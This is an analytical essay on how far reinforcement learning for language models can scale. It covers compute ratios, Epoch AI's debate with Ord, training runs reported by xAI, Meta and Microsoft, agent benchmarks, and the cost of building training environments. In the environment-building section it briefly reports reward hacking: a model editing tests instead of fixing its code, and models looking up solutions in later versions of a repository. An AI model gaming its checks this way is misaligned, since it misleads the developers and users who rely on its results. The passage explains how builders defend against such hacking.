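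Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in 2025, instead cites an outside estimate that R1's RL used about 20% as much compute as pretraining. At that ratio, RL compute would match pretraining compute after only a fivefold increase. The 3.75% figure is probably closer, because it is based on DeepSeek's own record of its GPU time, while the 20% figure is an estimate of arithmetic operations with wide uncertainty. Epoch AI also reports that RL used less than 1% of the base model's pretraining compute for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But both models had first trained on reasoning written by other models, so they are weak evidence of how much RL compute is needed to improve on the best existing models.

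Starting from R1-Zero's 3.75%, the cost of further increases looks like this:

| RL compute, as a multiple of R1-Zero's | RL relative to pretraining | Total training compute, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| 27 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 37 |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by a third, the second multiplies it by 3.5, and the third multiplies it by 8. If Ord's slope holds, all three increases bring the same gain.

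OpenAI's step from o1 to o3 came when scaling up RL still added little to total training compute. Khatri and colleagues describe a more than tenfold increase in RL compute for that step, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In an example by Ord, such a step raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Getting the same improvement from inference would triple the compute used for every answer.

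But in July 2025, a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 suggested that RL had already reached the scale of pretraining. If so, another tenfold increase in RL would take 5.5 times the total compute. Ord estimates that the industry had increased RL about a millionfold by then, while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would take about a million times the total compute. He illustrates this by imagining every GPU in xAI's data centre replaced with five data centres as large as the original, which then train for five years on the world's entire electricity supply.

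### How fast RL can keep growing

RL compute can grow faster than total training compute only while it is a small share of the total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times the RL compute. At that rate, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

At these rates, RL that started with one twenty-seventh of the largest run's compute would catch up with it in about seven months. If RL started with one thousandth, catching up would take about 15 months. After that, RL compute can't grow faster than total training compute without taking compute from pretraining, so a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

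This slowdown follows from the difference between the two growth rates, so it doesn't depend on Ord's reading of the charts. It would happen even if every tenfold increase in RL remained as useful as the one from o1 to o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and RL became important. If part of that acceleration came from RL catching up with pretraining, that part won't continue indefinitely.

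Epoch AI also warns that developers may run out of suitable hard problems. It adds that they may need many experimental runs to find out which problems and rewards work, which could make the total cost far higher than that of the final run. But better data and algorithms may have caused most of the progress so far, in which case improvement could remain fast after compute growth slows.

### Thirty times as many tokens

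Ord's evidence that RL pays off mainly through longer chains of thought comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Claude Sonnet that was probably its starting point. His figures separate the gain at the same answer length from the further gain with answers up to about 30 times as long:

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH | 6 points | 28 points |
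| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

The split assumes that the models differed only in reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the source of the data, calls this assumption debatable. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, RL's share of the gain at equal length was even smaller.

RL contributed to the gains in both columns. Simply giving the older model 30 times as many tokens wouldn't have produced the gains in the second column, because it hadn't learned to use them. The columns are more useful for showing who pays, since only the gains in the second make every answer more expensive.

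The o1 training chart may also combine the two effects. If o1's answers grew longer during RL, as R1-Zero's did, part of the gain that Ord attributes to RL compute also required more inference compute. The benefit of RL at a fixed answer length would then be smaller than it appears in the chart.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to Ord, agrees that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs, and that for tasks a model can already solve with more inference compute, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. It disagrees with Ord about the slope and how long the extra costs will last.

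The first objection is that Ord read his slopes from only a few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The missing axis numbers are a smaller problem, because Ord found a labelled copy.

A better training method could also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI points to the ScaleRL experiments, where the full recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a GRPO recipe did. If OpenAI had doubled its RL slope, it would match the inference slope, and the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget, so its RL training has likely become somewhat more efficient since o3.

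A doubling is harder to justify from this comparison. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ScaleRL runs were much smaller than OpenAI's. The GRPO recipe is also a weak baseline. Khatri and colleagues found that longer runs stayed close to the forecast only for stable recipes such as ScaleRL and MiniMax's. Further fixes add little to a sound recipe, so if OpenAI already had a sound recipe for o1, it couldn't have gained as much from them as a company that started with plain GRPO.

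The best-supported part of the reply is that costs are falling. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of three, but that took just eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. It falls because smaller models learn from larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and both software and chips improve.

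At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may look faster on benchmarks than in real work, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be more brittle. Cheaper inference should also make RL less expensive, since much of an RL run consists of generating attempts. The same budget would then buy more improvement, even if the gain from each increase in compute stays the same. But users who want the strongest model will still pay the initial cost with each new release.

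### Tasks that more thinking couldn't solve

An exchange rate between RL and inference only makes sense for scores that both can reach. Suppose a model's score on a set of tasks levels off at 40%, however many tokens it uses, and further RL raises that limit to 60%. No amount of extra inference would have taken the original model to 50%, so there is no exchange rate at that score. Epoch AI argues that RL has made possible many tasks that extra inference alone could not, including many of those that the research organisation METR uses to measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

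This is the most serious limitation of Ord's comparison. Slopes on AIME measure the value of RL where more thinking would also have helped, but not the value of raising the limit, which is much of the reason to do RL. However, Epoch AI also notes that these harder tasks usually take more steps, so the new abilities are still expensive each time they are used.

How much further RL can raise that limit may depend on whether a model can benefit from longer reasoning than it used in training. Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes models that can from those that can't. Suppose a model was trained with at most 100,000 tokens per task. If it gets no better beyond that length, developers have to train it on longer attempts to extend its range. If it keeps improving at a million tokens or more, Tillman calls this compute extrapolation.

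He measures it from N, a level of compute per task chosen so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks at or below it. Using a slightly higher maximum from a few unusual tasks would be misleading, because the model can't have learned much from them. He then asks how far past N the score keeps rising, and how quickly. If f(C) is the score that the trend below N predicts at compute C, the score beyond N is

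f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose a model scores 60% at N, and the earlier trend predicts 80% at 100 times N. If the model reaches 70%, p is 0.5, meaning that extra compute outside the trained range raises the score half as much as the trend inside it predicts. If the score stays at 60%, p is zero.

Tillman thinks o1 and R1 gained little or nothing beyond their trained range, and developers began to achieve compute extrapolation only within the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some subjects. He expects it to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer used per task in training, so they can't easily check this.

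If he is right, the o1 and o3 charts understate what a given amount of RL can now achieve. A developer could train on attempts of 100,000 tokens and still get better results by letting the model use ten million at inference. This would avoid much of the rising cost per step that may have flattened the RL slope. The gains would still depend on inference, though, which supports Ord's view that a growing share of progress has to be paid for with every use.

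### What a steeper slope would change

Ord's claim that RL scales worse than inference is plausible for AIME and uncertain elsewhere. His millionfold estimate is too sensitive to its assumptions to show how much room for improvement is left. The constraint on growth is much better established, and a calculation shows how much it matters even if Epoch AI is right about the slope.

While RL used only a small share of training compute, that share grew quickly: RL compute rose tenfold every four months, and even on Ord's slope each rise improved performance as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. Once RL compute grows only as fast as total compute, at fourfold a year, the same slope makes a year's growth equivalent to a twofold increase in inference compute. If better methods have doubled the slope, a year's growth is equivalent to a fourfold increase, still far less than the roughly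 thirtyfold equivalent of a year at the earlier pace.

To keep up that pace, developers would need gains from sources besides RL compute, such as better base models, more varied tasks, or recipes that keep improving. These are also known methods, so slower growth in RL compute limits only one source of improvement.

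## Large training runs of 2025 and 2026: what developers report

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total training budget. xAI's Grok 4 may have reached that point in July 2025. Over the following year, benchmark scores did not start to rise more slowly, which might have happened if rapid growth in RL compute had been the main source of progress across the industry. But developers publish so little about their training runs that it is hard to tell how much of the continued progress came from RL.

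### What xAI, Meta and Microsoft disclosed

xAI said that it spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* repeats more of xAI's account: the company ran RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, made training six times more efficient, and greatly expanded its supply of checkable training data.

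Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s and cost $490 million. If half of that was RL, the RL run used more than a thousand times as many GPU-hours as the longest ScaleRL run, which took 100,000. However, Epoch AI had to assume how far xAI scaled up training from Grok 3, so its estimate isn't an independent check on the company's claims. It is also unclear whether the tenfold increase already includes the sixfold gain in efficiency. If it doesn't, the effective increase was sixtyfold. None of these figures show how much each increase in RL compute improved the model.

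Two later publications include training curves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announces the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is a technical report on Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Tasks used for scoring | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, pass@1 and pass@16 | Training steps | Training tasks | Log-linear |
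| Muse Spark, accuracy | Training steps | Unseen tasks | Smooth rise |
| MAI-Thinking-1, reasoning run, pass@1 | Training steps | AIME 2025 and hard LiveCodeBench problems | Log-linear |
| MAI-Thinking-1, coding run, pass@1 | Training steps | SWE-bench Verified | Log-linear |

All four curves measure training in steps, which take more compute as the model's attempts get longer. This makes the curves hard to compare with the o1 chart or ScaleRL, which both measure compute instead.

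### Muse Spark

Meta concludes from the first pair of curves that RL made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less diverse. The rise in pass@16 is weak evidence for the diversity claim. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 5% to 20%, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 56% to 97%, even if it has learned no new approach. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models overtook RL models only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a curve that stops at 16 may be too short to show whether the base model would overtake the RL model.

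The accuracy curve is more informative, because a model can't improve on unseen tasks by memorising answers. Its value as evidence about other kinds of work depends on how closely the unseen tasks resemble the training tasks. Meta calls the gains predictable, but recognising a log-linear shape after a run is easier than forecasting a curve partway through, as Khatri and colleagues did.

Meta also reports that some of the gains didn't require longer answers. Its RL rewarded correct answers but penalised thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then caused it to compress its reasoning and solve problems with far fewer tokens. It then lengthened its answers again and scored higher still. This suggests that RL can raise the score a model reaches at a given answer length. Ord's comparison of two Claude models had suggested that this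 was the smaller part of RL's benefit.

### MAI-Thinking-1

The base model for MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of which are used for each token. Microsoft AI avoided AI-generated text in its pretraining data and started RL from a checkpoint that had not been trained on any reasoning traces. This makes the result easier to interpret than that of NVIDIA's ProRL experiment, whose starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026, so RL can bring a large model close to a perfect score on these exams without a stronger model to imitate.

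Microsoft uses GRPO with a few changes. One automates DAPO's loosened limit on how much a token's probability can rise. The limit starts at 2.5 times the old probability, instead of the usual 1.2, and the software raises it towards 5 times whenever the model's choices become too uniform. Another change caps the size of updates that GRPO normally leaves unlimited, because those updates had sometimes caused sudden instability.

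Microsoft also filters problems by how often the model solves them. The model first makes 16 attempts at each problem, and Microsoft keeps only problems with a success rate between 5% and 80%. The model then makes more attempts at these, for a total of 128 each, and training uses only the problems it solves 10% to 80% of the time (13 to 102 correct attempts). A problem with a 2% success rate would average two or three correct attempts in 128, but it would almost never qualify until training on other problems had raised that rate. The model's long improvement therefore came from moving steadily to harder problems rather than from trying to learn from very rare successes.

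Large training runs need a large supply of problems. Microsoft's reasoning run drew on more than 5 million, including a hard subset of over 550,000. The full set was nearly a hundred times as large as the one used in the ScaleRL runs, so Microsoft's run was much less likely to run out of hard problems.

But the MAI-Thinking-1 curve doesn't show what RL does to a fixed model. Microsoft raised the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so part of the gain required more inference compute. It also replaced the base model during the run by fine-tuning a newer pretrained checkpoint on about a million successful attempts from the RL run, then continuing RL from there. Microsoft calls this self-distillation and also used it to recover when a run became unstable and its scores collapsed.

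Microsoft's self-distillation method carries much of the progress from RL over to a new base model, so a developer who switches to a larger model for a higher ceiling doesn't have to repeat all of the RL. The new model had more room to improve when it was trained on attempts from several late stages of the earlier run rather than the final stage alone. A wider range of problems helped more than additional attempts at each problem. A developer who can keep replacing the base model this way isn't limited by the first one's ceiling, although each replacement requires more pretraining.

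Microsoft trained separate specialist models for reasoning, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their outputs and finished with a short RL run. Adding reasoning problems to the coding run made training more stable and improved the model's performance on software and tool-use tasks. Training on those tasks did not affect its reasoning on single-answer problems.

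### The benchmark record since October 2025

Benchmark scores have kept rising since Ord published his essay in October 2025. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has gone up by about 14 to 15 points a year. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, and 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate. The two figures cover different periods, so the difference is weak evidence of acceleration, but neither suggests a slowdown. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that set of mathematics problems, so Tier 4 can no longer measure improvement.

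This record is evidence against the idea that progress would stall soon after RL compute caught up with pretraining compute, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic behind the expected slowdown in RL compute growth. Other developers may have used much less RL than xAI in mid-2025, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and could have kept increasing it cheaply for another year. Gains from other sources may also have offset slower growth in RL.

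### Why the gains can't be credited to RL alone

Base models improved over the same period. Meta says its new pretraining recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which scored above the trend on coding tests in early 2026, costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd takes this as a sign that the model may be about five times larger. In that case, Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it can't keep repeating. He adds that a single model's lead could also be a fluke.

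Developers also use far more compute to run their models. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Naam writes in a post on parallel agents that about 10,000 copies of the model worked on it at once for 88 hours, which would be about a century of work for a single copy. RL may have made the model good enough for this to succeed, but the result doesn't show how much RL contributed.

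New ideas may also account for some of the improvement in scores. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its latest models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), post-training researchers credited people with every idea they named, both for GPT-6 Astra and for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Pretraining researchers said the same about the first model, but said they had worked out some ideas for the second in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of these ideas may be small improvements to known methods, and others may be larger advances. If each release depends on several of them, the trend in scores can't show what existing methods would have achieved without them.

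The pattern of progress across subjects suggests that RL had a substantial effect. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without access to external tools, a setup that recent RL training hasn't focused on. If better base models had caused all of the acceleration, it should have appeared more evenly. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. Developers may also have collected more pretraining data in mathematics and programming, which would produce the same pattern.

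### The closest thing to a controlled comparison

Of these developers' disclosures, Muse Spark's accuracy curve comes closest to isolating the effect of RL. It tracks one model's accuracy on unseen tasks during RL training, so changes between generations of base models can't explain the rise. However, the length of the model's answers also changed during training, and without the total compute, outsiders can't work out how much compute a further gain would require.

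The next best comparison is between Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI presented the two models as having equal amounts of pretraining, with ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4. If Grok 4's RL compute equaled its pretraining compute, its total training compute was about 80% higher than Grok 3's. But xAI also expanded its training data and improved its algorithms at the same time, and the comparison has only two data points.

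ScaleRL varied one choice at a time and measured compute, so it controls the conditions far better than either, but its runs are small. No published experiment yet combines its level of control with a run as large as Grok 4's. Any estimate of how much further reinforcement learning can improve the largest models therefore has to be extrapolated from small controlled runs or inferred from large uncontrolled ones.

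### Anthropic's faster progress

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, with unusually good access to the company's data, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration, at a rough guess 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

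This leaves the role of RL open. Total training compute could have grown at the old rate while Anthropic moved more of it from pretraining to RL. Researchers with AI assistance could also have built better training environments, found better recipes or improved pretraining. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

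METR, which was better placed to judge than most outsiders, saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the review and has no confidence in this conclusion. METR also warns that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster.

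The size of the acceleration depends on which models one counts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models make this reading hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks much of the public acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

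Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics who observe that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. This is compatible with METR's finding if much of the additional compute went into experiments and running models instead of final training runs. That would mean progress continues but becomes more expensive.

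### OpenAI's real research tasks

Benchmarks consist mostly of well-defined problems with clear answers, which also suit RL. OpenAI has published data on messier work, the tasks that its own researchers give to coding agents. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam) examines the first release, from September 2026, which covered January to July. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help 86% of the time. They reached 80% success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and the results for July were much like those for the whole period. By this measure, the performance of OpenAI's models stayed roughly flat for seven months while benchmark scores kept climbing.

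Naam compares this with what the benchmarks would predict. On METR's tasks, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time has roughly doubled with every five-point gain on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, that length should grow about sevenfold annually. By the same rule, GPT-6 Astra should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 11 hours. Some gap is expected because the tasks differ, but this one is very large.

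OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, gives a more favourable picture. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A simple calculation shows that these results and Naam's reading can both be right, although they seem to conflict.

Take three hours or so (2.8, the geometric midpoint) as typical of the shorter group and twice that for the longer one. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 for the shorter group and 0.15 for the longer, so doubling the length of a task halved the odds. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length cut them by only 37%. Extending both patterns to shorter tasks gives these estimates:

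| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at 50% success grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, not far from the threefold growth the index would predict, while the length at 80% success hardly changed. These estimates are rough because they extend well beyond the two groups they come from. But the March pattern also predicts 88% success on a seven-minute task, close to the 86% that OpenAI reported for tasks under 15 minutes.

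The agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but only slightly more reliable on short ones. This is a little surprising, since RL is supposed to be best at making existing abilities reliable. Some of the remaining failures may have nothing to do with ability. If one task in ten is impossible as described, a model has to solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and still gets only 16 minutes for OpenAI. Similar data from Google give about nine minutes.

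The improvement on long tasks is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents, as Infobae notes. Avoiding tasks that agents handle badly would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved, while delegating harder work would make the figures understate the improvement.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. In October the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that required code for running models efficiently. Research has also grown much less than token use. By Naam's count, each OpenAI researcher came to use 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. A developer can therefore have plenty of room to improve benchmark scores but much less room to improve performance on the work the benchmarks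 are meant to represent.

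## Coding and computer use: the supply of training tasks

One way to narrow the gap between benchmark scores and real work is to train models on more realistic tasks, but some kinds of work are much easier to turn into training tasks than others. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel compares coding with computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Both are easy to check, since a program can run tests on code or look up whether an agent ordered the right item from Etsy. Yet coding has advanced much faster. Patel thinks this is mainly because developers can make thousands of identical copies of a coding task and reset them at will, but can't do this with a live website.

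### Why training needs identical copies

A coding task usually runs in a container, a packaged copy of the files and software that a program needs. A developer can give a thousand agents the same repository with the same missing feature, score their work, and delete the containers. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that the systems of some developers can run more than 10,000 environments at once. (This is Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis.)

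A thousand agents can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon detects and blocks bots. It has also sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the training-environment industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. Scale AI, which sells simulated environments, adds that an agent that is still learning could do real damage in a live system.

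Because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, random interference from a live website slows learning. Suppose a careful way of completing a purchase succeeds 60% of the time and a careless one 40%. If the website also blocks four in five attempts at random, the success rates fall to 12% and 8%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4, but the random variation in the results shrinks much less, so telling the two methods apart takes about nine times as many attempts.

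Developers can get around this by building replicas of Gmail, Slack and other common software. Patel thinks this work is slow and labour-intensive for now, but expects computer use to improve a great deal once AI can build accurate replicas itself. If he is right, progress has been slow because models have had too little practice, which known methods can fix.

### How far computer use has come

Progress in computer use no longer looks slow on short tasks. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reports that OpenAI's score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop tasks, rose from 47.3% with GPT-5.2 to 75.0% with GPT-5.4, above the human score of 72.4%. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Many of these tasks take a person only a few minutes. Digitalic also cites Epoch AI's finding that a model can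 solve about 15% of the benchmark's tasks from a text terminal and take shortcuts with Python scripts on another 30%, so part of the improvement may come from better coding.

Longer tasks are much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. On average, it met 54.8% of a task's requirements. Each task has about 27 requirements, so an agent that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about a quarter of the tasks.

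Later models have done better, but the results come from different versions of the test:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark team, June tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark team, June tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
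| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic, August tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, only tasks that work offline |

Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks these results, warns that Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its Fable 5.1 run. The table also lists two completion rates for Opus 5, from different testers, that differ by eight points. Comparisons within one developer's results are safer. In Anthropic's figures, which Vellum repeats, full completion rose from 36.1% for Fable 5 to 41.7% for Fable 5.1. In Meta's table for *Muse Spark*, the partial score rose from 47.6% for version 1.2 to 66.9% for version 1.3.

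Partial scores are also a poor guide to how often an agent finishes tasks. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3, at 73.0%, but completes fewer tasks (28.3% against 32.0%). *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that there were still large gaps between agents and people on long tasks in November on OS-Omni, a newer benchmark.

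It is harder to say whether computer use is still improving more slowly than coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 is 7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, while its scores on three coding tests are 21, 6 and 1 points higher. OpenAI's agents also did much worse on the company's own research tasks than benchmarks would predict, so coding may appear to be ahead partly because its benchmarks are tidier than OSWorld 2.0.

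### Eyesight, length and the lack of copies

Patel also attributes slow progress to pretraining, which includes far less good visual data than text, and to video, which quickly fills a model's context window. But poor vision, which would make agents misread the screen or click in the wrong place, does not seem to be the main problem on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents handle individual actions well but forget constraints, miss messages that arrive during the task, guess when they should ask, and don't verify their work. No model spent more than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. GPT-5.5 did about as well on tasks needing visual precision, with a partial score of 51.2%, as it did overall.

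This doesn't rule out the visual explanation. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, so it often avoided the screen. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used more than 67,000 human annotations to examine progress through subgoals on shorter tasks, and still found mistaken clicks among the important causes of failure. Vision is improving quickly, though. Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place on a screen, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is more than twice the gain in its partial score on OSWorld 2.0, which suggests that the rest of the difficulty comes from something other than vision.

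Length makes training harder even with perfect replicas. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent may take ten times as many steps and still get a single reward at the end. Attempts are also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0, so 64 attempts at one task would cost about $4,600 at those prices. (A developer training its own model pays less than the list price.)

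Even so, the need for copies of websites is well established. XLANG Lab rebuilt 31 web services because live ones change their layout, block bots and keep a history that nobody can reset. These problems are worse in training, which takes far more attempts than a benchmark. OpenAI has bought replicas of hundreds of websites to train its agents, according to Kourabi and Patel. Its large gain on OSWorld-Verified fits Patel's theory, but OpenAI also improved its models in other ways. Copies seem to be necessary for fast progress in computer use, but they may not be enough for long tasks.

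### How to build an environment

Building an environment starts with a task. In one task from OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them with charges at a bank, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. OSWorld 2.0 is a test, but training environments need the same parts.

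The builders next make the simulated software, which includes replicas of the expense portal, inbox and bank. A trip must have the same dates and amounts in all of them. A language model plays the employee and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one task, because a repository takes little work to set up. Replicas are easy to build badly. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders have AI write a buggy website, which is useless for training.

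The check compares the final state of the software with the task's requirements, so the agent can meet them by any route. In OSWorld 2.0, programs test most requirements, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context. The requirements judged by the language model make up 11.5% of the total score.

Builders then have to look for ways an agent could score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. If a task asks for the shortest walking route but the check only looks at the stops along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. The OSWorld 2.0 team had a coding agent write tests of each check, asked two people to complete each task independently, and studied attempts by several strong models. They also looked for checks that rejected good work over harmless formatting differences. Loopholes do more harm in training than in testing because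 RL makes a trick more likely each time it earns a reward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned to edit the tests instead of fixing its code, and other models have looked up the solution in later versions of the repository. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment.

The last step is to calibrate the difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including a success. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so someone has to check by solving it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the hardest become learnable as the model improves, and dropping tasks once the model solves them about 70%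 of the time.

### What tasks cost

The market is private, so most prices come from suppliers and their customers:

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Replica of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| One supplier's contract | Often $1 million or more per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

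The replicas are cheap by the standards of large AI developers. Replicas of three hundred simple websites would cost $6 million. Even a $300,000 replica adds only $1,000 to the cost of each task if it supports 300 tasks. Barber and Denain, citing The Information, report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went to replicas. For comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 was about $19 billion.

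Money is therefore not the main limit on the supply of tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but it is hard to supervise them, check their work, and make sure they aren't handing it to a language model. Some interviewees sell environments, so they profit if developers believe that quality is scarce.

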